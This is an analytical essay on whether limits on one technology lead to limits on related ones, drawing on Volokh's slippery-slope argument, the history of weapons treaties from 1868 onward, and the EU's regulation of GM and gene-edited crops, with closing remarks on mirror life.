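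*Slippery Slope Arguments*, from the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, opens with a case from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993, when the local health commission was concerned with children's access to cigarette machines, its vice chairwoman said there was no "slippery slope" towards a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. However, many American cities restricted smoking in those years, so Princeton might have done the same without the earlier measure. Volokh acknowledges that it is often hard to tell whether a first step caused a later one or the later one would have happened anyway.

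### Inspectors already on the payroll

Some people oppose a ban only because it would be expensive to enforce. If the government already has the equipment, staff or records from an earlier ban, that objection disappears, even though their moral views haven't changed. Volokh's main example is gun registration. Without a list of owners, a government that wanted to confiscate guns would have to search every home, which would be expensive and anger the public. Registration would let it search only the owners' homes, and might also give judges legal grounds to approve the searches.

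A government that runs a narrow scheme well learns how to run a broader one. Its success also reassures voters who liked the idea but doubted that officials could carry it out. If the narrow scheme fails, those voters will trust officials even less. An enforcement agency also employs people who tend to want its powers extended, out of both conviction and self-interest.

A hypothetical vote shows how far costs alone can move a legislature toward a broader ban. The legislature's 100 members are considering a narrow ban, A, on one technology, and a broad ban, B, which also covers related technologies. The same inspectors could enforce either ban.

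| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | No ban | B |
| 20 | B | A | No ban |
| 31 | No ban | B | A |
| 14 | No ban | A | B |

The 31 members in the third row would rather have no ban because they think inspectors cost too much. But if the state is going to pay for inspectors anyway, these members want the inspectors to do more than enforce one narrow rule.

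If somebody proposes B at the start, it fails 20 to 80. A passes 55 to 45, with the votes of the first two groups. Once the inspectors are at work, somebody proposes replacing A with B. The 20 who always wanted B now have the support of the 31, and B wins 51 to 49. The legislature has adopted a ban that 80 of its members would have rejected at the start, even though no member's ranking has changed.

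This wedge is fragile. It fails if B needs different inspectors, because the 31 then have no reason to extend the ban, or if a new law needs 55 votes. Volokh assumes a 55% threshold in similar examples to represent the many obstacles a bill must pass. The second step still succeeds in Volokh's examples, but here A would barely pass and B would get only 51 votes.

B may not last, either. If the 31 still count the cost of the inspectors, they prefer no ban to B, and a motion to repeal B passes by 80 to 20. B survives, by 51 to 49, only if they regard the money as already spent. That is reasonable for a laboratory or a register of owners, but less so for inspectors' salaries, which the state could stop paying next year.

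Some first bans, such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the treaty against landmines, created no permanent body of inspectors, so campaigners who hope to build on those treaties have to rely on other mechanisms.

### Why announcing a wedge can defeat it

In the invented vote, the 35 members who wanted only the narrow ban helped pass it and got the result they liked least. If they foresee that the narrow ban will lead to the broad one, they will vote against it, because they prefer no ban to a broad ban. The narrow ban then fails by 20 to 80. This is also worse for the 20 supporters of the broad ban, who would have preferred the narrow ban to none. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, in which a measure that a majority likes on its merits fails because some of its supporters fear what will follow.

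A campaigner who announces that A is the first step towards B therefore gives the 35 a reason to defect. Some campaigners have done so anyway. Pete Shields, the founder of the American group Handgun Control, openly described registration as a preliminary step to confiscation, and Aguirre and Jones also made their argument about precedent in public. Announcing later steps can attract supporters who care mainly about the later limits, such as the readers Aguirre was addressing, while driving away those who want only the first. In the invented vote it can only reduce support for A, because the members who want B are already voting for A.

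Keeping quiet may not work either. Most voters cannot predict how a legislature will split over a future bill, but they can see who is behind the present one. Volokh thinks it can be rational for them to oppose even a modest proposal from a group known to want much more, unless the proposal is clearly very good. He calls this rule of thumb the "ad hominem heuristic" and admits that it may make politics nastier. A proposal can also arouse suspicion if it is too modest to achieve the group's stated aims, since voters will guess that another will follow.

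A barrier between A and B would reassure the 35. Volokh suggests, for example, that a constitutional right to own guns could make it safer for people who fear confiscation to vote for registration. He also suggests combining a new restriction with the relaxation of an old one, so that neither side looks unstoppable afterwards. A ban on one technology could similarly include protections for research and related products. But a barrier strong enough to reassure the 35 would also prevent campaigners from using A to get B. Campaigners who want only A lose nothing by accepting the barrier, but those who want B must either give it up or refuse the barrier, which would confirm the 35's suspicion that they want B.

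## Have bans on one weapon led to bans on others?

Governments have banned particular weapons by treaty for more than 150 years, so there is a long record on which to test the opening wedge argument. Several of those bans followed an earlier ban on something similar, but it is harder to show that the earlier ban helped bring about the later one.

Researchers writing in *International Affairs* in 2025 examined this question for early bans. They call these bans ex ante regulation, meaning legal limits on a weapon that does not yet exist or that armies have not yet used extensively in battle. There are few such cases, and the researchers chose three from different periods and with different outcomes: explosive bullets in 1868, bombing from the air from 1899, and blinding lasers in 1995. For each weapon, they traced the military reasons for keeping it, the moral reasons for giving it up, and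 what later lawmakers did with the early rule.

The researchers concluded that early rules are worth having even when they fail. They argue that a weapon, once regulated, rarely goes back to being unregulated. They also argue that the rule exerts a "gravitational pull" on similar technologies, because lawmakers facing a new weapon look for analogies in existing law. They therefore want early rules "judged twice", once on how well they controlled their target and once as a building block for later rules. This goes further than the opening wedge argument, which requires campaigners to win the first ban, because the researchers give credit even to a first ban that collapsed.

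### From exploding bullets to expanding ones

In the 1860s armies acquired bullets that exploded on hitting a hard surface and could blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 newer versions also exploded inside people. Russia offered to renounce them if other states did, and in 1868 nineteen states signed the St Petersburg Declaration, which forbids explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. At Britain's insistence the ban applied only to wars between the signatories, so Britain could still use the bullets in its colonies.

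The preamble justified the ban on grounds that applied to far more than these bullets. It said that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons which "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" are contrary to the laws of humanity.

In the 1890s Britain began making a bullet at Dum Dum, outside Calcutta, that expanded on impact instead of exploding. When critics objected in Parliament in 1898, the government replied that the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 covered only explosive bullets. It found it harder to answer the charge that the new bullets broke the declaration's spirit. At the Hague Peace Conference in 1899, the president of the commission dealing with the bullets pointed out that the proposed ban resembled wording Britain had approved in 1868. Every delegation except the British and American ones voted for the ban.

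This is the best evidence that a ban on one weapon can lead to a ban on another. Delegates used the first ban to argue for the second, against a government that was trying to avoid it. They relied mainly on the reason given in the first ban's preamble, because the ban itself did not cover bullets that merely expand. The 1899 text has also lasted. The 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court repeats its description of the bullets, and Coupland and Loye knew of no proven violation when they wrote *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning Expanding Bullets* (2003).

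But the other governments had their own reasons for banning a British bullet. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas 2026) explains that few armies besides Britain's used expanding bullets in combat, so a ban let the rest claim a success in arms limitation while giving up little. The ban did not cover the new small-bore rifles of other European armies, which could injure people just as badly. The British surgeon Alexander Ogston argued that a bullet's speed and weight caused most of the damage. If the delegates had judged by injuries alone, they would have had to condemn most modern ammunition.

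The analogy also lacked sufficient evidence. A German professor, Paul von Bruns, had fired bullets into animal carcasses and reported terrible wounds, which helped start the campaign for a ban. British critics objected that he had used soft-nosed hunting bullets rather than the ones from Dum Dum. An American delegate complained that the conference was condemning the British bullet without proof. Britain joined the ban in 1907, by which time, according to Chas, it had abandoned its plans to use expanding bullets in combat. The United States never joined, and its military manual still treats expanding bullets as lawful unless their makers intend them to cause superfluous injury.

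The 1868 declaration probably made the 1899 ban easier to win, because it gave Britain's rivals an argument that Britain had already accepted. They would have wanted the ban anyway, and might have found another argument for it.

### The five-year ban on bombing from balloons

The 1899 conference also agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. Delegates were troubled by the inaccuracy of balloons, but made the ban temporary because they expected a more accurate, steerable balloon soon. In the terms used here, the ban was a moratorium, and it expired in September 1905.

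In 1907, diplomats at the second Hague conference drew up a renewal of the ban on dropping explosives from balloons, to last until the end of a third conference. Aviation had advanced by that year, and most of the great powers had lost interest in restraint. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, an entry in a Swedish legal database, lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia among the states that did not sign or ratify the renewal. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. The third conference never met, so the ban is formally still in force.

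Britain refused to ratify the 1899 ban, when one of its most senior soldiers was urging the army to explore bombing from balloons. By 1907 it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, and it supported renewing the ban. France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing it, largely because they had made progress in aeronautics. All of these governments knew of the same precedent, and they decided based on what they expected to gain or lose.

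The campaign for a permanent ban still influenced later law. In 1907 delegates added the words "by whatever means" to an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, to cover attacks from the air. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which built on the earlier texts and prohibited bombing meant to terrorise civilians. Governments never adopted these rules, but the League of Nations invoked them in the 1930s when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. A Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963, when it considered whether the atomic bombings had been lawful. In 1977 states agreed on formal rules for air attacks on land targets in a protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

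The *International Affairs* researchers see this as a failed ban that kept later law possible. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of past attempts to limit weapons, count the 1907 rule on undefended towns as a failure. They note that Germany defended its 1939 bombing of Warsaw as legal because the city had defences, an excuse that the surviving 1907 wording allowed.

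It is hard to know how much credit for the 1977 agreement belongs to diplomats who met 70 years earlier. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in between, which might have led to new rules even if nobody had ever tried to ban bombing from balloons. The claim is also hard to disprove, because a rule that collapses can still be judged a success if it later helps to produce another one. Without a deadline for that second judgement, almost any early rule will pass. Campaigners who want a ban on autonomous weapons to help with limits on AGI also cannot wait 70 years for it to do so.

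### Blinding lasers and the limits of a narrow ban

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then held expert meetings and in 1994 published a pamphlet that linked blinding lasers to poison gas, as described earlier. In early 1995, two types of laser that could blind people came on the market, which made the danger more believable. The US Department of Defense dropped its opposition to a ban and cancelled its research programme. That October, states agreed to ban the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

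Earlier agreements helped here because campaigners did not need to persuade anyone to create a treaty or a forum. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus, had existed since 1980, and states could add protocols to it. Campaigners could also argue from the old principle against unnecessary suffering.

The same CCW conference dealt with anti-personnel landmines, and only 14 states supported banning them. The forum, procedure and humanitarian principles were the same as for blinding lasers, but armies had millions of mines and relied on them, while nobody had yet fielded the lasers. The existing institution made it easier to ban a weapon that states were willing to give up, but its consensus rule let any state that wanted to keep mines block a ban.

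In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the ban on blinding lasers to CCW delegates as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons. It pointed out that delegates had raised similar concerns about both weapons, including the spread of cheap weapons to terrorists and the effect of a ban on legitimate technology. In 1991 experts had warned that rich countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. According to Human Rights Watch, this warning helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had them.

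The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof replied that the two weapons had little in common. Her paper *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) combined two historical analyses into a list of 12 conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. For example, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective, if armies have another way to do the same job, or if states have already regulated something similar. Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. In particular, armies could still use lasers to aim and to dazzle enemies temporarily. Autonomous weapons met only one condition, an active campaign by civil society.

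The laser ban has not spread to other lasers, either. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* observes that international law forbids a laser designed to blind a soldier but permits one that burns the soldier to death. If the ban encouraged further bans, one would expect other anti-personnel lasers to be banned first. Defenders of early rules could reply that 30 years is too soon to judge, given how long the rules on bombing took. But governments agreed to this ban because it was narrow enough to leave them free to use lasers for almost everything else, and that narrowness also limits how much it can help later bans.

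### Landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

The treaties banning anti-personnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017) look more like a deliberate sequence. It started with a weak rule, a 1980 CCW protocol that allowed armies to use mines but required them to keep the mines away from civilians, for instance by marking minefields. Many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and they were killing thousands of civilians.

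In 1991 an American veterans' foundation and the German organisation Medico agreed to launch a campaign for a complete ban on landmines. Six organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines the following year. When the CCW failed to agree on a ban, the campaigners met the 14 governments that supported one to plan what to do next. Canada hosted 75 states in Ottawa in October 1996 and challenged them to return within a year to negotiate a treaty. In 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. This history complicates the wedge argument, because governments turned to a ban out of frustration with the earlier rule, not because that rule had succeeded.

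Many of the same organisations then campaigned against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Some of the bombs don't explode when they land, and later kill people who find them. Supporters again worked outside the CCW with governments that already wanted a treaty, and 94 states signed one in Oslo in 2008. Scharre and Lamberth think the landmine ban "likely enabled" this treaty.

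The two treaties also have a similar design. In each, states promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, but the definitions exclude some weapons that closely resemble it. The landmine treaty leaves out mines that vehicles set off. The cluster munitions treaty leaves out weapons that release fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, aims at a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. Australia had insisted on keeping an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the drafters wanted the stigma of a total ban and put the exceptions in the definitions. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had already used the words "never under any circumstances", so the promise did not originate with the landmine treaty.

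The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons began in 2007 and modelled itself on the landmine campaign. It built a coalition of organisations, worked with willing governments, and talked about what nuclear weapons do to people instead of how they deter enemies. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty that bans developing, testing, possessing and using nuclear weapons. Like the landmine treaty, it commits its members "never under any circumstances" to do what it prohibits. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined.

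The staff, tactics and wording thus moved from one weapon to the next, but the United States, Russia and China have joined none of the three treaties. Support also shrank as the campaigns moved to weapons that armies valued more. By 2022, 164 states had joined the landmine treaty and 123 the cluster munitions treaty, while about 70 had ratified or acceded to the nuclear ban. The later treaties had fewer members partly because they had had less time to attract them.

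Going ahead without the reluctant powers works best when the willing states have weapons to give up. After 1997, states destroyed or removed more than 53 million stockpiled landmines, and 29 countries had destroyed all their cluster munitions by 2022. Campaigners used the same methods to win the nuclear ban, but it has not removed any warheads. The states that joined had no nuclear weapons, and nearly all of them had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 not to acquire any.

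States have since begun to leave the older treaties. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Lithuania became the first state to leave a humanitarian arms control treaty when it withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Shortly afterwards, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave the landmine treaty, and all five had left by February 2026.

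The five states cited the war between Russia and Ukraine, and fear of Russia is enough to explain why its neighbours wanted mines and cluster munitions at the same time. The first exit need not have made the others easier. The original bans may also have had a common cause. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the Cold War many governments might have felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway. If so, the same calm that produced the landmine treaty would have helped to produce the next one.

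### A survey of 44 attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth looked at many more cases. Their list contains 44 attempts to limit weapons, beginning with ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows. They count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, whether or not it led to anything else. They do not add up the results, but their ratings come to:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
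| Successful, or mostly so | 25 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Short-lived | 3 |
| Successful at first, later collapsed | 3 |
| Partly successful | 3 |
| Overtaken by technology, but observed in spirit | 1 |
| Unknown | 3 |

These figures make arms control look easier than it is. Most entries are agreements that states reached, and the list omits many proposals that failed, such as the American plan of 1932 to abolish bombers. Scharre and Lamberth say that arms control is the exception, and that states usually compete without it. The totals also depend on how one groups the agreements. Five treaties on American and Soviet or Russian nuclear arsenals, signed over almost 40 years, count as a single entry, so the list cannot show whether each treaty made the next easier to reach.

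The survey explains the results by desirability and feasibility. The desirability of a limit depends on how the weapon's military value compares with its horribleness, which may come from the injuries it causes, the civilians it kills or the political order it upsets. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and check on each other, and how many of them have to agree. A limit has the best chance when both are high.

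Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor in whether states want a limit. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have mostly given up chemical weapons because chemical weapons are far less decisive in battle. Clarity also matters, and complete bans have usually done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, which armies tend to stretch in wartime. Of the three rules on the list that only regulated a weapon's use, those on submarines and landmines failed, and the one on incendiary weapons had mixed success.

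The survey also supports the wedge argument to some extent. Scharre and Lamberth write that arms control is often "path-dependent", meaning that earlier choices shape later ones, and that successful limits build on earlier successes with similar technologies. Their examples include the Cold War treaties on nuclear arsenals and the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, which followed ancient prohibitions on poison. They treat path dependence as one of several influences on feasibility, and describe most of the links as likely, not proven.

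### Precedent, or weapons that nobody needed?

Related weapons can be banned one after another even if no ban affects the next. Suppose that armies can do without half of all families of weapons but value the other half, and that a campaign to ban a weapon has an 80% chance of success in the first group and a 10% chance in the second. Suppose also that campaigners try to ban two weapons from each family, and that the first result has no influence on the second. The second campaign will still succeed 72% of the time after a first success, but only 23% of the time after a first failure, because a first success suggests that the family is one armies can do without. Someone who looked only at the results might conclude that winning one ban had tripled the chance of winning the next.

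The *International Affairs* study cannot rule this out, because all three of its cases had an early rule. It includes a failure, and the researchers acknowledge that bans are easiest to win when a weapon seems to have little use. But learning what an early rule adds also requires cases without one, such as landmines. Armies had used them for decades before any treaty dealt with them, and campaigners still won a ban. Neil Renic of the University of Hamburg presented a broader project on the timing of weapons law at an Oxford University seminar, using six cases to compare rules made before a weapon's use, during its early use and after long use. Even that comparison may mislead if governments act early mainly on weapons they do not want.

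The 1899 conference comes closer to a fair test because its declarations on expanding bullets, poison gas and balloons all started from the same precedent. As lagen.nu notes, all three cited the St Petersburg Declaration in their preambles. The ban on expanding bullets held, but the ban on balloons lapsed once aircraft looked useful. The ban on gas broke down in April 1915, when Germany released chlorine at Ypres, trying to end the stalemate on the Western Front. Germany argued that the declaration covered only gas from projectiles and that its troops had opened canisters by hand, but both sides were soon firing gas shells.

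A shared precedent may have helped all three bans to pass, but it did not keep them in force. Whether each ban lasted depended on how useful the weapon seemed at the time, which was not always how useful it turned out to be. Gas, for example, caused less than 1% of the deaths in the First World War and had little effect on the result. States banned its use again in 1925, and in the Second World War the major powers largely did not use it on the battlefield, partly because each expected the others to retaliate.

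Some bans suggest that precedent also influences which weapons states prohibit, since low military value does not fully explain them. Police officers may fire expanding bullets at criminals, but most armies may not fire them at enemy soldiers. Governments may use tear gas on rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using it as a weapon of war. Scharre and Lamberth see no clear reason why death by poison is worse than many other deaths in war. Someone designing rules from scratch would be unlikely to make these distinctions, which make more sense as the result of older bans.

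For weapons that great powers value, the record is much less encouraging. The law scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, concludes that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse when it becomes central to military power. States have sometimes accepted looser limits on such weapons. In 1922 five naval powers capped their fleets of battleships and aircraft carriers. Ford, a former senior US arms control official, writes in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* (2021) that talks in 1927 to extend the limits to smaller warships failed mainly because Britain and the United States both considered cruisers vital. The two countries reached a compromise in a 1930 treaty, but Japan abandoned the system in 1936. The first treaty did lead to another, but both capped the number of ships without banning any type.

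Which weapon campaigners should try to ban first depends on whether past bans succeeded mainly because of precedent or because the weapons had little military value. If precedent mattered more, any winnable ban is a reasonable start. If low military value mattered more, banning a weapon that no army wants will do little to limit a technology that governments want badly.

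## Have limits on one civilian technology slowed related ones?

The weapons bans that lasted mostly covered weapons that armies could do without, so they are a poor guide to technologies that people want. Genetically modified crops are a better test. By 2018, farmers in 26 countries were growing them on 191.7 million hectares (Ichim 2020, *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*). The European Union had restricted these crops since 1990, and in July 2018 its highest court applied the same restrictions to a newer technology, gene editing.

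### Europe's rules on genetically modified crops

Most GM crops are transgenic, meaning breeders have inserted a gene from another organism. Under the GMO Directive of 2001, the EU's main law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), anyone who wants to sell one must first obtain an authorisation, which depends on an assessment of the risks to health and the environment, and must then label, trace and monitor the product. *Development of Wheat With Hypoimmunogenic Gluten Obstructed by the Gene Editing Policy* says approval costs $35 million and takes six years, with politicians making the final decision.

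Ichim counts three GM plants that the EU had ever authorised for cultivation. Only one, an insect-resistant maize, was still available in 2018, when farmers grew it on about 121,000 hectares, nearly all in Spain. *The place of Europe in the new plant breeding landscape* reports that national governments have also been able to forbid the growing of EU-authorised crops since 2015, and that at least 16 did so that year. In *Regulation of gene-edited plants in Europe* (2023), the plant scientist Holger Puchta describes the result as a de facto ban on growing transgenic crops in most European countries. But by 2020 Europe had approved about 80 kinds of GM plant for import.

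### How the rules reached gene-edited crops

Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR cut DNA at a chosen point and can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. Breeders had long changed genes more crudely, by exposing plants to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. Both methods are forms of mutagenesis, and French law exempted all mutagenesis from the GMO rules.

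Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations challenged that exemption in court. They argued that herbicide-resistant plants made with the new techniques were as risky as transgenic ones. The French court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the Directive.

The judges sided with the farmers on the new techniques. According to *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), a press summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union, all mutagenesis produces GMOs because it alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally. The Directive exempts only techniques that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record, which gene editing was too new to have. The Court added that the risks of gene editing "might prove to be similar" to those of transgenic crops,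 since editing can produce the same effects as introducing a foreign gene and can produce new varieties far faster than older mutagenesis. It therefore found that exempting gene editing would undermine the Directive's purpose and the precautionary principle, which lets lawmakers act before they have proof of harm.

So a limit on one technology did spread to a related one, and campaigners helped by asking judges to interpret an existing law. No legislature chose to copy the rules on transgenic crops. Where legislators and regulators had a freer choice, they often decided not to extend the limits. The United States, for example, exempted both gene editing and the older kinds of mutagenesis. *The evolving landscape around genome editing in agriculture*, written before the European Commission finished a review of the rules in 2021, names New Zealand as the only place besides the EU to regulate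 gene editing under its GM rules, and there too a court had made the decision.

This is weaker evidence for political precedent than it first appears. The restriction spread because the drafters had defined GMOs broadly and exempted only familiar techniques, so the rules covered anything invented later by default. Campaigners who want a first ban to spread could draft it the same way, but they would then have little say over which inventions it covered.

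### Did the ruling slow gene editing?

On 5 June 2018 scientists at Rothamsted Research in England began a field trial of gene-edited camelina, an oilseed crop. Seven weeks later the ruling made the plants legally GM while they were still in the ground. The scientists responsible, Faure and Napier (2018), asked in a title whether this was *Europe's first and last field trial of gene-edited plants?*

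Many companies cut back on gene editing after the ruling. Jorasch (2020), in *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques*, reported a survey of 62 plant breeding companies. Around 40% of the small and medium-sized companies stopped or reduced their work on gene editing and similar techniques, as did a third of the large ones. All the large companies and about a fifth of the smaller ones shifted product development towards markets outside the EU. About half of the smaller companies kept at least some projects going at the same level. Much of their research used gene editing to learn what particular genes do, and the ruling hardly affected work that never leads to a plant for sale.

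There are two reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Jorasch works for Euroseeds, the seed industry's association, which ran the survey to give the Commission evidence for its review of the law, so the companies had a strong incentive to stress the damage. Also, only about six large companies took part, so a third of them is just two companies.

Critics of the ruling also cite declines that began before it. *The evolving landscape around genome editing in agriculture* remarks on harm to innovation, then reports that only 8% of agricultural CRISPR patents come from Europe, against 60% from China. Those percentages come from a count, described in *The place of Europe in the new plant breeding landscape*, that covers 2012 to 2018, so they can show almost nothing about the effect of a ruling made in July 2018. *Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* reports that Europe's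 share of the world's investment in agricultural research fell from a third in the mid-1990s to under 10% in 2013. The older GM rules may have contributed to that fall, but Europe's share could also have fallen because other countries invested more.

Field trials had also collapsed before the ruling. Ichim found that applications for trials of GM plants fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, during an unofficial moratorium, and by 89% in the eight years to 2018. It is hard to blame this decline on the Directive alone, because trials peaked at 124 in 2006, when the Directive had been in force for several years. Ichim also mentions hostile activists and the destruction of trial plots. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (2024) attributes the end of trials in Germany in 2017 to a political choice that had nothing to do with regulation.

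Field trials of gene-edited plants have meanwhile increased from almost none. *Field trials of plants derived from new genetic engineering* (2025), by Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, counts about 60 authorised in the EU since 2016. The group's *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026) counts about 100 in Europe including the UK. Roughly 40 were therefore outside the EU, many of them in the UK, which left the EU in 2020 and loosened its rules on gene-edited plants in 2023.

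The British figures are probably the best evidence that the EU's rules held gene editing back. The UK had been under the same Directive and the same ruling, and the number of trials rose when it relaxed the rules. The evidence is imperfect because Britain already had some of Europe's most active plant laboratories, and ran 17% of the EU's trials of GM and gene-edited crops between 2015 and 2020.

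There is less evidence that research moved abroad. The *Worldwide study* says that some French researchers and companies had to take their trials to the UK or Argentina. But its review of 33 scientific articles on gene editing and field trials found no general pattern of European laboratories moving trials to more permissive countries. The study suggests that most laboratories either ran no trials or had not yet published the results. If so, the restrictions prevented some trials altogether, which is harder to notice than a move abroad.

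Trial counts can also make strict countries look more active than they are, because nobody has to enter a trial in a public database when a country exempts the plant from its GM rules. The *Worldwide study* found 23 gene-edited trials for 2022 and 2023, more than half of them in Europe. American data on gene editing are incomplete, partly because of such exemptions, so this count does not show that Europe led the world.

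The evidence suggests that the ruling delayed products more than laboratory research, though nobody has measured the delay well. The commercial loss may still be small. The *Worldwide study* counted only three gene-edited crops that had reached the market anywhere by 2024, even in countries with permissive rules.

### How far the EU has loosened its rules

Many scientists thought the ruling was illogical because it restricted editing, which makes a few chosen changes to a plant's genome, while the law exempted radiation, which scatters mutations across it. A group of 116 European research institutions protested in a letter to the Commission's president, according to *European Court of Justice delivers no justice to Europe on genome-edited crops*. The same article argues that nobody can enforce the distinction, because an edited plant may be identical to one produced by radiation or ordinary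 crossing.

*Removing politics from innovations that improve food security* reports that the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food risks, has concluded that the hazards of gene-edited crop varieties do not differ from those of conventional ones. *Biosafety of Genome Editing Applications in Plant Breeding* argues more cautiously for assessing each application according to its particular risks, which would rule out both a general exemption and a uniform set of tests.

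In a 2021 review, the Commission found the law unfit for some of the new techniques. It also questioned whether plants with similar risks should face different levels of oversight, according to SCNAT's *EC study on new genomic techniques*. The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, and the European Parliament and the member governments adopted them on 17 June 2026.

The new regulation sorts gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants in the first category have a limited number of changes that could also have come about through conventional breeding, and they are exempt from most of the GMO rules. Plants in the second have larger or more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment and an authorisation, and national governments may still ban their cultivation. The *Worldwide study* checked the recent European trials of gene-edited plants against the criteria proposed at the time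 and found that all of them belonged in the first category.

The EU has only partly loosened its rules. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot enter the first category, however small the edit, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Seed bags must carry a label, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category. The regulation does not cover farm animals or microorganisms, which Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) criticise in *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU*. Opponents think the regulation loosens the rules too much. *New GMOs* (2026), a statement on the news site EUbusiness, accused the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

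The regulation entered into force in July 2026, but the European Commission says it will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GMO rules still cover gene-edited crops. Judges extended the restriction in a single ruling, but undoing even part of it will have taken ten years. This is a mild case of lock-in, the growing difficulty of changing rules once people depend on them.

This case is encouraging for people who want limits to spread. A rule written in 2001 restrained a technology that barely existed at the time, and it did so for years despite opposition from most plant scientists and much of the seed industry. Parts of the restraint will survive the reform.

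The opening wedge argument depends on the later limits being desirable, but here the limit spread to a technology that many scientists considered safer than the one the rules were written for. It also hit products with small markets hardest. Low-gluten wheat for people with coeliac disease would start as a niche crop, and a small company could not recover $35 million from it, whereas a multinational might recover that sum from a widely grown maize.

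Members of the public seem to have drawn a finer distinction than the law did. In a 2010 survey that Ichim cites, 33% of Europeans supported GM apples, but 55% supported apples whose added genes came only from the same species or from one that breeders could cross with it. The law treated both kinds of apple alike because it classified plants by how breeders made them. Regulators considered a plant's actual dangers only afterwards, in the risk assessment that few companies could afford. A first ban defined by technique is likely to spread to whatever uses a similar technique, whether or not it shares the danger.

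### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things mostly use one form of each. Mirror life would be an organism, perhaps a bacterium, built from the opposite forms. None exists. Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

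In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the dangers of mirror organisms, as CNRS Le Journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes. They mainly feared that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would not attack them. They wanted nobody to create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Their proposal was for a moratorium, since it included a condition for lifting the restriction.

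Few scientists seem to oppose preventing mirror life. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" thinks creating it is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) quotes Glass in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* but adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, describes scientists pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions on the research. Governments were at an earlier stage. In November 2026 Glickstein was still writing for officials who might be new to the idea, and RAND described the policy discussions as "emerging".

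One difficulty is deciding how broad a ban should be. Mirror molecules are not alive, and they could help scientists develop better medicines. A rule against creating a mirror organism would still allow that work, but a rule against "mirror biology" would restrict it. If lawmakers chose the broader wording, they would repeat what happened with gene-edited crops, where a limit meant for one technology also restricted a more useful related one.

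A moratorium on mirror life would be a weaker precedent for other fields than it looks, because governments would be giving up very little. No company sells mirror bacteria and no army relies on them. The precedent could still be attractive, since scientists would have given up a line of research years before anyone could complete it. But anyone who cited it in favour of limits on a profitable technology would meet the same reply as those who cite the ban on blinding lasers. Nor would the absence of mirror bacteria in 2040 show that the moratorium had worked, since they might have proved too hard to make.

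### Technologies that nobody built

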